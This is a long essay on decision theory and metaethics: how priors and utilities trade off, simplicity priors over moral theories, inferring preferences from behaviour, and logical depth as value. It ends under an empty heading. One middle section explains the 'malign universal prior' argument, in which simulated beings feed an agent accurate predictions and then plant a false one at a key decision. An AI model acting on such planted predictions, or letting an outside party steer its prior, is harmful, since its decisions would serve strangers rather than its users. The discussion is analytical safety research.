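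Tomas thinks that dry and wet summers are equally likely, but he cares more about crops in dry summers, when his neighbours go hungry. He values any crop 1.6 times as much as Ines does if the summer is dry, and 0.4 times as much if it is wet. His expected utility is 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 for sorghum and 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 for rice, the same as Ines's.

The trick works for any number of worlds. If p is one prior and q another, and u(a, s) is the utility of act a in world s, then

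$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(a,s)\right]$$

provided that neither prior gives a probability of zero to any of the worlds. Every act keeps its expected utility, so Ines and Tomas would agree about any other crop as well.

Ruth has the same prior as Ines but likes rice more, and values a rice crop at 5.

| | Chance of a dry summer | Value of sorghum if dry | Value of rice if wet | Expected utility of sorghum | Expected utility of rice |
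|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Tomas | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ruth | 0.8 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If 0.8 is the correct probability, neither Ines nor Ruth is wrong about the weather, but they sow different crops, so fixing the prior does not determine an agent's goal.

### Three unknowns and two equations

A critic in the discussion compared Newsome's argument to trying to solve for three unknowns (an agent's prior, its goals and its actions) with only two equations. The first equation sets the agent's prior equal to the objective one. The second is the rule of decision theory that the prior and the goals together determine the actions. Many combinations of goals and actions satisfy both equations. The critic offered the analogy of discovering that the ideal width for a rectangle of pebbles is 13. We would then know to arrange 26 pebbles in two rows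 and 130 in ten, but not how many pebbles to have.

Newsome had remarked, before the critic drew this comparison, that nobody observes a prior or a utility function on its own, and that both are only maps of an agent. The critic could accept this. Given the correct prior and an agent's decisions, we can infer something about its goals. If a farmer sows sorghum and we attribute the prior of 0.8 to her, we can infer that she values a rice crop at less than four times a sorghum crop. But this method takes the decisions as given, and we could also use it to infer a utility function for someone who poisons wells.

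The argument seems to conflate two things we could do to Tomas. We could redescribe him as a man who has the correct prior and Ines's utility function. This changes none of his decisions, so it doesn't criticise them. Or we could persuade him that he is wrong about the weather, which is a real criticism, but only of his beliefs. If he keeps his values, the expected utility of sorghum rises to 1.28 and that of rice falls to 0.24, and he will make some decisions differently. For example, if a new variety had tripled the value of his rice crop, he would have sown rice before the correction (1.8 against 0.8) but sorghum after it (0.72 against 1.28).

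An objective prior would still rule out some patterns of preference. Suppose there are three equally probable worlds, and an agent would rather learn that it is in world a than in b, and in b than in c. Then it must also prefer the news "a or c" to the news "b or c". If its utilities for a, b and c are 3, 2 and 0, the expected utilities are 1.5 for "a or c" and 1 for "b or c". An agent that preferred "b or c" might be assuming that a is improbable. If a has a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.45 each, the expected utility of "a or c" is only about 0.55. So an objective prior could show that this agent has misjudged how likely a is. But the prior would not rule out an agent that wanted c most and a least, provided its preferences between news like "a or c" and "b or c" were consistent with that ranking.

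The exchange also gives no reason to start with the prior. Another LessWrong writer started with values, and concluded that choosing a prior is part of spelling out one's preferences and will be just as complicated. The writer's method combines probabilities with utilities. Suppose the three equally probable worlds, a, b and c, have utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0.5. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to 1 and obey the same laws as probabilities. A weighted average of the original probabilities (90%) and these products (10%) gives world a 0.35 and world c about 0.32. If the utilities also change to about 1.38, 1 and 0.58, the agent ranks every piece of news as it did before, although its probabilities now favour the worlds it likes. Someone who knew only the agent's ranking could not tell which set of probabilities was its real prior.

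### What choices reveal about belief

Decision theorists have studied this difficulty for decades as the problem of state-dependent utility, in which the same thing is worth more in one state of the world than in another, as crops are to Tomas. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage hoped to infer people's beliefs from the bets they choose, and Savage's axioms seem to yield a single probability for each event. But *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) explains that these probabilities are unique only if a prize has the same utility in every state, and people's choices cannot show whether it does.

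Baccelli illustrates this with a case based on work by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving 1 euro if an event happens and 1 euro if it doesn't. If a euro has the same utility either way, the event must have a probability of 1/2. But suppose a euro buys 1 dollar if the event happens and only half a dollar if it doesn't. Then the same person is indifferent between 1 dollar if it happens and 50 cents if it doesn't. If a dollar has the same utility either way, and twice as many dollars are worth twice as much, the probability is 1/3. The probability inferred from the person's preferences therefore depends on which currency is assumed to have the same utility whether or not the event happens.

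*Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (Karni 2007) shows that new evidence does not help. Suppose Ines and Tomas hear a forecast of rain, which is twice as likely before a wet summer as before a dry one. By Bayes' rule, Ines's probability of a wet summer rises from 0.2 to 1/3, and Tomas's from 0.5 to 2/3. Rice is now worth 1 to Ines and sorghum 0.67, while to Tomas they are worth 0.8 and 0.53. Both switch to rice, and the ratio of rice's value to sorghum's is the same for both.

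Many theorists think choices can identify beliefs only when people have some influence over what happens. In Karni's theory, people choose an action and a bet together, such as a diet and a health insurance policy, and under further conditions only one set of probabilities fits their choices before and after they receive new information. Baccelli argues that influence isn't necessary, because some alternatives to expected utility theory have less trouble identifying beliefs from choices. Asking Tomas what weather he expects would be simpler, but theorists in the strict behavioural tradition do not accept verbal reports as evidence.

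This literature supports Newsome's claim about the exchange, but in it the exchange is an obstacle to measuring belief. It doesn't imply that belief and desire are the same, and confusing them can lead to practical mistakes. In Karni's example, an employer attributes the wrong prior to a worker and so designs a contract that fails to give the intended incentives.

The LessWrong discussion cited the physicist E. T. Jaynes for the exchange, but Jaynes kept priors separate from loss functions (utility functions with the sign reversed). In *Probability Theory*, he points out that the theory alone doesn't determine when an inspector should reject a batch of goods, because that also depends on the costs of being wrong. *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions* quotes his view that people with similar priors get along, while people with similar loss functions compete for the same things.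 For example, two people who agree about the weather can still fall out if they both want the same field.

### Should everyone have the same prior?

In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) considers defending the title's claim by arguing that we can always describe people as sharing a prior if we may adjust their utility functions freely. He rejects this argument because the same freedom would let us describe them as having different priors, and because calling an event unlikely means something different from calling it unimportant.

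*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* illustrates the difference between probabilities and values with two imaginary donors. April and Autumn both fund malaria prevention because they think research on making AI safe has only a 0.001 per cent chance of working. Success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives, so the research is worth 100,000 lives in expectation, and they expect malaria prevention to save more. Then both switch to the research. April has come to believe that its chance of success is 10 per cent, which makes it worth a billion lives. Autumn's estimate hasn't changed, but moral arguments about the long-term future have convinced her that success matters far more. To value the research as highly as April does, she would have to value success at 100 trillion lives. If a philosopher refuted those arguments, Autumn would go back to funding malaria prevention,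 but April would keep funding the research.

Hanson's argument for common priors concerns where priors come from. If you learned that someone had just used a brain probe to change your prior at random, you would probably want to undo the change. Hanson generalises this by imagining agents who do not yet know which priors they will receive. The prior each agent actually gets should match what it would believe on learning who had received which prior. The agent must therefore regard its own prior as informative about the world, and other people's priors as uninformative except as clues to its own. This is hard to believe if the same genetic lottery made you cheerful and your sister gloomy, but the difficulty disappears if the two of you share a prior.

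Wei Dai, another writer on decision theory, objected with the case of a programmer who flips a coin to decide whether a robot will expect coins to land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. The robot has no reason to think this flip is a guide to other coins. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* defends Hanson by arguing that the objection applies to a slightly different position, which requires agents to believe a rational process created them. Hanson could also reply that the robot, like the person with the probe, should want a different prior once it learns about the coin. But even if Hanson is right that everyone ought to share a prior, Ines and Ruth already share one.

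### Priors that serve somebody else

Newsome also had the idea that an agent with a perverse prior ends up serving another agent's goals. Suppose a sorghum merchant could directly raise Ruth's probability of a dry summer from 0.8 to 0.9. The expected utility of sorghum would become 0.9 and that of rice 0.5, so she would sow sorghum, as the merchant wants. An observer who assumed that she still had the correct prior would infer that a sorghum crop was worth 1.125 to her and a rice crop 2.5.

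Conversely, this suggests defining a preference as false if the agent acts on it only because its prior is wrong. The definition fits Ruth well, but to apply it we need to know both the correct prior and what she really values. The merchant's preferences also don't count as false under this definition, though they may be greedy or cruel, because the merchant has an accurate view of the weather. The example does show that whoever sets an agent's prior can steer its actions without changing its values.

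Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that something like this could happen to the universal prior. Mark Xu sets out the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The universal prior favours short programs, however long they take to run. Some short programs simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings may evolve in a few of these universes. If the beings discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that programs simulating their universe have substantial weight in the universal prior. Some of these programs produce their output by reading one spot in that universe at regular intervals. The beings could control that spot to influence anyone, in any universe, who uses the prior to make decisions. They would first transmit accurate predictions, so that the evidence did not eliminate their program, and then a false one when an important decision depended on it.

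The shortest way to predict our world could be to simulate another one. Xu compares this to a version of the programming language Python in which every character outside quotation marks must appear ten times in a row. For nearly any task, the shortest program would be ordinary Python inside quotation marks, plus a command to run it.

Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such beings and a spot for the program to read, whereas the observations leading up to an important decision would fill at least a million bytes. Xu also suggests that the beings might ignore most potential audiences, caring about only one universe in a million to a billion and one decision in a thousand. This would multiply their influence in those cases by a factor of a billion to a trillion, as if their program were 30 to 40 bits shorter. If their program were only 5 bits shorter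 than the best honest one, and no other programs mattered, it would have 32 times the weight and so about 97 per cent of the total.

Solomonoff's limit on prediction errors would not prevent this. It would stop the beings from lying forever, but a single confident false prediction uses up only a small part of the limit, and one lie at the right moment might be enough.

Xu argues that a program needs no extra instructions to cheat, because it only simulates a universe and the inhabitants think of cheating themselves. Beings with different aims might cancel one another out, but a single simple universe could outweigh all the rest, because each extra bit of length halves a program's weight.

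*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a LessWrong post, raises the more basic difficulty that no program can compute the universal prior, so beings inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. One reply is that understanding a method well enough to influence it may take much less computing power than carrying it out, since algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency. This seems right, but the beings would still have to predict an actual decision in another universe, and Xu's figures don't establish that they could.

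If the argument works, the universal prior is not neutral in the way Newsome needs. An agent that adopted it would sometimes act on the wishes of strangers, as Ruth acts on the merchant's. The strangers would have this influence because their physics is simple, which is no evidence that their wishes are good. If the argument fails, the prior may be free of their influence, but it still doesn't determine whether Ruth should prefer rice.

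Values also affect how an agent should respond to the threat. Suppose it is 97 per cent likely that an agent is in a simulation run by such beings, where its choice matters by 1 unit, and 3 per cent likely that it is outside, where the choice matters by 1,000. The expected stakes are 0.97 inside and 30 outside, so it should act as though it were outside. LessWrong commenters noted that this response assumes the agent already knows its utility function. An agent still using something like the universal prior to discover what to value might be open to manipulation about its values too.

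### Caring about the prior itself

Beings who manipulated the universal prior would do so as a means to something else. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* proposes making such influence an agent's goal. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent chooses as if it were deciding what its program does wherever that program runs. To make such an agent care about our world when nobody knows the world's true physics, the paper proposes picking a string of 0s and 1s and having the agent make that string as probable as possible under the universal prior.

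An agent's choice can affect the prior, because the prior depends on what every program prints, including programs that contain the agent. Suppose program 10 of the toy machine contains an agent who decides whether the program prints A or B. If the agent chooses A, m(A) = 0.875 and m(B) = 0. If it chooses B, m(A) = 0.625 and m(B) = 0.25. Which one it chooses depends on whether it wants m(A) or m(B) to be high.

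The post's example is a string that describes the shape of a paperclip. A powerful enough agent would cover our world with paperclips so that as many programs as possible printed the string. The agent could instead be told to keep paperclips and staples in balance by minimising |P(A) − P(B)|, where P is the universal prior and A and B are the strings for paperclips and staples. Another option is to choose strings that describe happy human brains. The post says this might be better than some alternatives but would still lose much of what people value.

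Even choosing a string leaves open how it relates to the physical memory that stores it. A commenter objected that the physical state of a computer memory looks nothing like the string it stores. Another replied that a short program could translate one into the other. The first doubted this, because specifying where to look and how to read the memory might take more information than specifying the universe and the string together.

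The proposal begins "If we like some bitstrings more than others", and that preference has to come from whoever writes the utility function. The universal prior is the same whether that person chooses happy brains or brains in agony, and whether the goal is to make the string more or less probable.

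## Can a preference for simplicity pick out the true moral theory?

A program can output a utility function as easily as a prediction, so the universal prior also covers values. If simplicity helps identify the true theory of how the planets move, perhaps it also helps identify what is good, and the moral theory with the shortest program is probably the true one. A preference for happy brains would then come from the prior, and nobody would have to add it.

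Many LessWrong writers would expect this to fail, because they accept the complexity of value, the thesis that what people care about does not reduce to one simple rule or a few. But in the discussion of Wei Dai's post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, one commenter, apparently the philosopher Toby Ord, pointed out that this thesis usually comes paired with anti-realism. The two go well together, because if value depends on what humans are like, it can get its complexity from them, and Occam's razor does not count against it. Moral realism goes equally well with simple values. The commenter thought the forum far too quick to dismiss that second pair, since 56.3 per cent of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism and only 27.7 per cent towards anti-realism. (Another commenter found that among specialists in metaethics the margin was just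 42.5 to 38.2.)

Counting bits shows why the razor gives different results for the pairs. Suppose that a list of everything humans value takes a million bits to write from scratch, but a 300-bit program can extract it from a full description of human beings. Anti-realists already believe in human beings, so complex values add only 300 bits to their account of the world. A realist who thinks that the same values hold as basic facts, whatever anyone is like, must add the whole million bits or explain why the basic moral facts happen to match the concerns of one species. A realist whose only basic moral fact takes 300 bits adds no more than the anti-realist does.

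This argument doesn't apply to every realist. The commenter noted that most realists in the survey lean towards naturalism, and a naturalist who identifies moral facts with facts about human flourishing can also attribute the complexity to human beings. It also doesn't give anyone a reason to be a realist, since an account of the world with no basic moral facts is even shorter. At most, it shows that if there are basic moral facts, we should expect them to be simple.

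The complexity of a set of values also need not match the complexity of the world it leads to. Wei Dai imagines an alien with all the values of a typical human plus an overriding desire to fill the universe with matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. If the alien succeeded, the universe would be rather simple, even though the alien's values would be no less complex than ours.

### A prior over moral theories

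The proposal is easy to write down. Let K(T) be the length of the shortest program that reads a description of an outcome and prints its value according to theory T. Then

$$P(T)=\frac{2^{-K(T)}}{Z}$$

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One of the shortest programs ignores its input and always prints 0, so one of the most probable theories is that nothing is better than anything else. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because the theory gives every option the same value and so can't affect a choice between them.

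The next few theories are more troublesome. It takes very little code to count the 1s in a description of the world, whereas a program that adds up happiness must first find the minds among the particles. If the two programs take 40 and 5,000 bits, counting 1s starts out 2⁴⁹⁶⁰ times as probable. An agent who let the prior decide would ignore every living thing and rearrange matter so that its description contained more 1s. (Another reference machine would put different trivia at the top.)

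Solomonoff induction also ranks some silly hypotheses highly at first, but evidence then demotes them. A hypothesis 20 bits longer than its rival becomes equally probable once it has correctly predicted, with certainty, 20 binary digits to which the rival gave even odds. This is why a bias towards simplicity is much more defensible in prediction than in ethics. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) argue in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that a universal bias towards compressible patterns is enough in every domain that has any structure to find. This counters a conclusion people often draw from the No Free Lunch theorems, that a learner needs special knowledge of its subject. The theorems show, roughly, that no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems.

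Bayes' rule shows what is missing in ethics. For two theories T and T′ and any data D,

$$\frac{P(T\mid D)}{P(T'\mid D)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(T')}\times\frac{P(D\mid T)}{P(D\mid T')}$$

"Pain is bad" and "pain is good" give the same probability to everything a camera could record, so the last fraction is always 1 and the prior odds never change. A sceptic in the discussion of Wei Dai's post asked what experiment could show, even in principle, whether murder is intrinsically wrong, if the world looks the same either way. Anti-realists ask this to show that there is no fact of the matter. A realist can reject that conclusion, but not by appealing to a simplicity prior, because without evidence the prior is only an initial guess. Moral intuitions might count as evidence, but we would then need to know how reliable they are.

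### How loud is each theory?

Someone might use the prior anyway and choose the act with the highest expected value across all the theories. Suppose Vera promised a dying friend that she would burn his letters, but his daughter would love to have them. Vera should hand them over according to a welfare theory, and burn them according to a fidelity theory. If the welfare theory's program takes 500 bits, the fidelity theory's takes 503, and no other theory matters, their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9.

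| | Probability | Value of burning the letters | Value of handing them over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 8/9 | 0 | 1 |
| Fidelity | 1/9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fidelity in smaller units | 1/9 | 20 | 0 |

With the first two rows, handing the letters over has an expected value of 0.89 and burning them 0.11. If we replace the second row with the third, the value of burning them rises to 2.22, which makes it the better option, even though those two rows express the same preferences in different units. The choice therefore depends on the units, and the weights in the bargain between distant agents had the same problem.

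Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, analyse this problem for an AI that is uncertain what people would want it to do. Write s(m) for the gap between the best and worst outcomes according to theory m. They show that the theory's influence on decisions depends only on the product of its probability and this gap, which they rescale and call its loudness:

$$L(m)=\frac{P(m)\,s(m)}{\sum_n P(n)\,s(n)}$$

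In Vera's case, the welfare theory has a loudness of 0.89 when both gaps are 1, but only 0.29 when the gap for fidelity is 20. The theory that nothing matters has a gap of 0, so its loudness is 0 however probable it is. Loudnesses add up to 1, like probabilities, but they don't measure how likely a theory is to be true.

So even with a perfect prior over moral theories, a decision would still require a way to compare the theories' strength. One remedy is to rescale every theory so that its worst outcome is worth 0 and its best is worth 1. But suppose that, according to the theory of fidelity, betraying a whole nation would be a thousand times as bad as breaking a promise to a friend. Rescaling then shrinks the weight of Vera's promise to about 0.001, and the theory has almost no effect on what she does, because of a betrayal she will never have the chance to commit. Fallenstein and Stiennon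 cite William MacAskill's argument that intuition often supports comparisons of strength between theories, but they doubt that it always does.

Letting the programs set their own units would be worse. A version of the fidelity theory with every value multiplied by 10¹⁰⁰ might take only 30 more bits. It would be about a billion times less probable but have 10¹⁰⁰ times as much at stake. Even larger multipliers also have short programs, so the sum has no limit, and expected value across theories is undefined. Somebody has to cap the scales to avoid this, and K does not determine where to set the cap.

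Fallenstein and Stiennon also compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, and point out that an agent uncertain about preferences can find out more, as their AI could by asking someone. Vera can ask the daughter how much the letters would mean to her, but the daughter can't tell her which of the two theories is true.

### Reading values off behaviour

Human behaviour at least provides data. Anyone who thinks morality rests on what people really want could look for the simplest explanation of what people do and infer their utility function from it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a simplicity prior is not enough to do this.

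They divide a person into two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning a number from −1 to 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that specifies what to do in every situation. A pair (p, R) explains the person's actual policy π if p(R) = π.

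Marta eats salad at lunch and cake at midnight. All the pairs in this table predict exactly these meals, though most of us would say that she wants to be healthy and has less willpower at night.

| What Marta wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To be healthy | Sensibly by day, weakly at night |
| Nothing at all | She does what Marta does, whatever she wants |
| To do exactly what Marta does | She takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
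| To do anything except what Marta does | She takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| To be ill | She reverses the sign of every reward, then plans as in the first row |

Mindermann and Armstrong call the middle three degenerate and prove that they are nearly as simple as any explanation can be. The proof starts with the shortest program for any pair that explains Marta's behaviour. A few more instructions apply the planner to the reward function, which gives her policy, and a few more build a degenerate pair from the policy. If the program takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 50, each degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,050 bits. For the last row, the extra instructions amount to two minus signs. The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which such operations are short, because a contrived language could encode the intended pair as a single 0.

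More data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what Marta would do in every situation. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply an earlier result about agents that don't know which reward function they should maximise. Whatever such an agent does, there is a reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

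A defender of simplicity can object that 50 bits, though small next to a million, means odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 in a prior. If the intended pair is the simplest way to generate Marta's behaviour, the shortest programs for the degenerate pairs contain it and are slightly longer, so the prior favours the intended pair. The theorem does not rule this out. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that the intended pair is appreciably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it contains information about biases that is not in the behaviour. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a human planner would have to quantify every such bias. People's judgements of what is irrational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

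The conjecture is plausible, but the reversed pair seems to me a more serious problem than the degenerate ones, because the problem doesn't depend on a conjecture. The reversed and intended pairs differ in length by a few bits at most, and the theorem doesn't establish which is shorter. If we used the prior to decide whether Marta wanted to be healthy or ill, the answer would therefore depend on an accident of coding.

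Mindermann and Armstrong see their result as an instance of Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. People do usually agree that someone like Marta has a weakness for cake rather than a hatred of health. Neither observation nor simplicity can explain this agreement, so Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share other assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong.

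### Goals as what an agent is good at

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, has proposed one such assumption, which is that agents pursue their goals more effectively than chance would. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define a measure that, restated for a utility function u, is

$$g(u)=-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\left[\,u(\pi)\ge u(\pi^*)\,\right]$$

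Here π* is the agent's actual policy and ξ is a way of drawing policies at random. If one random policy in 1,024 would serve u at least as well as the agent does, g(u) is 10. Kosoy then gives each candidate utility function a probability proportional to

$$2^{-K(u)}\times 2^{\,g(u)}$$

so that a function gains from being simple and from being one that the agent serves unusually well.

Suppose a robot in a maze makes 20 turns, each left or right, and gets out. About a million routes are possible, and 1,024 of them reach the exit. The complexities in this table are invented, but their order is realistic.

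| Possible goal | K in bits | Chance that a random route does as well | g | g − K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the exit | 6 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 4 |
| No goal | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Avoid the exit | 8 | 1 | 0 | −8 |
| Follow exactly this route | 22 | about 1 in a million | 20 | −2 |

The goal of reaching the exit gets about 97 per cent of the total weight. Every rival that troubled Mindermann and Armstrong gets little. The robot does no better than chance if we assign it no goal or the goal of avoiding the exit, and the goal of following exactly this route takes too many bits to describe.

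The method depends heavily on ξ. Suppose that a 100-bit program steers a robot through 1,000 turns and that ξ treats every sequence of turns as equally probable. The goal of doing whatever the program does takes little more than 100 bits to specify, but a random route matches the program's with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the goal scores nearly 900. By the same reasoning, the method might assign a person the goal of acting exactly as a copy of their brain would. Kosoy and Appel suggest a ξ that favours simple policies. A random policy would then match the 100-bit program with probability roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the score would drop to about 0.

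Even with a good choice of ξ, the method can mistake a regular failing for a goal. If adding "and eat cake at midnight" to Marta's utility function makes it 20 bits more complex but raises g by more than 20, the method implies that she wants the cake. That may be right, but the method assumes that people's failings are not too systematic, and psychologists have found many that are. Comparing the complexities of two goals also requires first choosing a format for goals. *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals* asks what the final goals of a mouse brain would be, and points out that different kinds of agent would need different formats.

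Kosoy and Appel's framework requires that running more computations never makes things worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome. The framework therefore can't represent the values of someone who thinks a world of endless torture would be worse than no world at all. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this conflict and list several responses, from revising the theory to accepting the conclusion.

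Perhaps further work will solve these problems. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes Kosoy's aim as having an AI reliably learn its user's values and act on them, and for that purpose the method ought to find an agent's own goals. But those goals don't bind anyone else. Like the inference from a farmer's crops to her values, the method would work just as well on someone who poisons wells, and it would infer a more skilful poisoner's goals with greater confidence. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), from Google DeepMind, likewise presents a measure of how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards any given utility function, good or bad.

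### Does morality compress?

All these proposals assume that the true moral theory is a utility function that a program can compute. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that utility functions cannot represent incommensurable values (values that no common scale can rank). If loyalty and beauty are incommensurable, a prior over utility functions gives the true moral theory zero probability.

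Moral particularists go further and deny that morality consists of principles. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known of them, argues that a consideration that favours an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. If I borrow a book from you, that is normally a reason to give it back, but not if I discover that you stole it from the library. We could add an exception for stolen books, but particularists expect that the exceptions would never end.

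Algorithmic information theory can make this dispute more precise. Number all the possible cases, describe them in non-moral terms, and let xₙ be the string of correct verdicts on the first n, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If some principle of k bits settles every case, then

$$K(x_n\mid n)\le k+c\quad\text{for every } n$$

where the left side is the length of the shortest program that prints the verdicts when given n, and c is a constant. A thoroughgoing particularist should expect this length to grow without limit as n increases.

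Dancy's examples do not show that it does. Suppose that an act is right if and only if it has an odd number of sixty relevant features. Each feature then counts for the act in half the cases and against it in the other half, depending on which other features are present, yet a very short program can compute every verdict. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge made the general point in *Principled Ethics* (2006) that principles can describe how reasons depend on context.

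Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that there must be some pattern, because people learn to use the word "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Sixty yes-or-no features allow more than 10¹⁸ combinations, which is far more verdicts than a brain could store one by one. So whatever method people use to judge new cases compresses the verdicts enormously, though perhaps only to the size of a brain. John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that a virtuous person's outlook can't be codified in rules, and a program that simulates that person's entire brain is not really a rule in his sense. The argument from learning also concerns people's verdicts, which may be incorrect.

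### Is the shorter theory more likely to be true?

Even philosophers who accept moral principles disagree about how many to expect. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), listed several basic duties, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs and helping others, and thought it more important for a theory to fit the facts than to be simple. By the facts he meant the considered convictions of thoughtful people. Brad Hooker replied in 1996 that if a single principle yields much the same duties, it is the better theory because it explains what they have in common. His principle is that we should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences.

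If convictions are evidence, we can calculate when a better fit outweighs simplicity. Theory A takes 300 bits and conflicts with 100 of our judgements about a thousand cases. Theory B takes 500 bits and conflicts with only 10. Suppose that each judgement is correct with probability r, independently of the others. Then B is more probable than A if

$$90\,\log_2\frac{r}{1-r}>200$$

The left side is the weight of the 90 extra conflicts, and the right side is the penalty for B's extra length. If our judgements are 90 per cent reliable (r = 0.9), the left side is about 285 and B is more probable. If they are 55 per cent reliable, it is about 26 and A is more probable. The two sides are equal when r is about 82 per cent. Peter Singer, who argued in 2005 that many moral intuitions are by-products of evolution and deserve little trust, would presumably choose a low value of r. Ross would choose a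 high one. If two theories conflict with equally many judgements, as Hooker thinks his theory and Ross's roughly do, the shorter one is more probable whatever r is, provided that 2 to the power −K is the right prior.

The simplicity prior has at least some record of success in science. Even there, according to *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, learning theory is unlikely to settle whether the world itself is simple. It can support a weaker claim about learners, which also applies to ethics. A long theory has more room to copy the errors in the judgements it is fitted to. Moralists who had worked out a detailed theory from the convictions of slave-owners might have done better with a cruder one that gave everyone's suffering the same weight. But this is advice about handling doubtful evidence, and it would be sound even if the moral truth were very complex.

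We also have no independent way to measure r, because to find out how often our judgements are right, we would need to compare them with moral facts learned in some other way. Simplicity cannot settle the value of r either. If B's verdicts are only "right" or "wrong", we can reverse all of them by adding a few bits to the theory. If we assume that our judgements are 10 per cent reliable, the reversed theory fits them exactly as well as B does if we assume that they are 90 per cent reliable.

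## Is organised complexity itself what has value?

Clément Vidal and Jean-Paul Delahaye argue in *Universal Ethics* that organised complexity has intrinsic value, which means that it is worth having for its own sake. This is a claim about what is good, whereas someone can use simplicity to choose a moral theory without thinking that simple things are good. Vidal and Delahaye want an ethics that any agent could apply, whether a person, a robot or an extraterrestrial, and that could assess any object in the universe. They point out that a purely human-centred code doesn't settle whether it would be wrong to destroy a newly discovered planet full of life.

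They need a measure of organised complexity, and reject several. They reject energy because making an aluminium ingot takes a lot of it, though the ingot isn't complex, while no energy flows through a finished painting. They reject Kolmogorov complexity because random strings have the most of it. They settle on logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced in the 1970s. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, had already suggested that depth comes closer than a count of bits to measuring value. A hot gas and the DNA of a California condor both take a great many bits to describe, but only the DNA is deep.

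### Depth as running time

*Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) relates Kolmogorov complexity to how far a string can be compressed, and logical depth (roughly, the running time of the shortest program) to how long the string takes to decompress. The table compares three strings of a million binary digits.

| String | Shortest program | Running time |
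|---|---|---|
| All zeros | a short loop | about a million steps |
| Coin flips | a copy of the string, with an instruction to print it | about a million steps |
| The first digits of π | a short calculation | much longer |

Printing a million digits takes about a million steps in any case, so the first two strings are as shallow as strings of that length can be. The digits of π are deeper because the program has to calculate them. (They are still not very deep, since a laptop can do it in about a second.)

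Length alone also adds depth. A string of 2¹⁰⁰ zeros takes at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps to print, so a long enough row of zeros is deeper than any given novel. Zwirn and Delahaye call such a string shallow relative to its length, and an ethics based on depth would presumably need a similar correction for length.

The rough definition is also unstable. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a billion steps, while another program has 1,003 bits and prints the string in a thousand. A trivial change to the reference machine could make the second program the shorter one, and the string's depth would fall from a billion to a thousand. Bennett's remedy is to consider programs that are slightly longer than the shortest. In the version used by Mondol (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of Determining Value*, the depth of x at significance level s is

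$$\mathrm{depth}_s(x)=\min\{\,\mathrm{time}(p) : U(p)=x,\ |p|\le K(x)+s\,\}$$

This is the running time of the fastest program that is at most s bits longer than the shortest. If s is 10, the string in the example has a depth of a thousand on both machines.

Bennett prefers a slightly different definition, which he explains in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012). An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps can itself be compressed by at least s bits. If programs are rival explanations of an object, anyone who thinks the object originated more quickly has to make at least s bits of ad hoc assumptions. A deep object therefore contains evidence of a long history.

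This definition leads to the slow growth law. No fast deterministic process can turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process is very unlikely to. A shallow object can be printed by a fast program that can't be compressed much. Adding a few instructions to carry out a fast deterministic process gives a program that prints the result quickly and still can't be compressed much, so the result is shallow too.

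Bennett illustrates the law with a flask of sterile nutrient. It will not turn into a bacterial culture by itself, but it will if someone adds a single bacterium, because that bacterium already has nearly all the depth of the culture. Vidal and Delahaye see the law as a reason for conservation, since nobody can quickly rebuild a deep object from nothing.

### Depth on different machines

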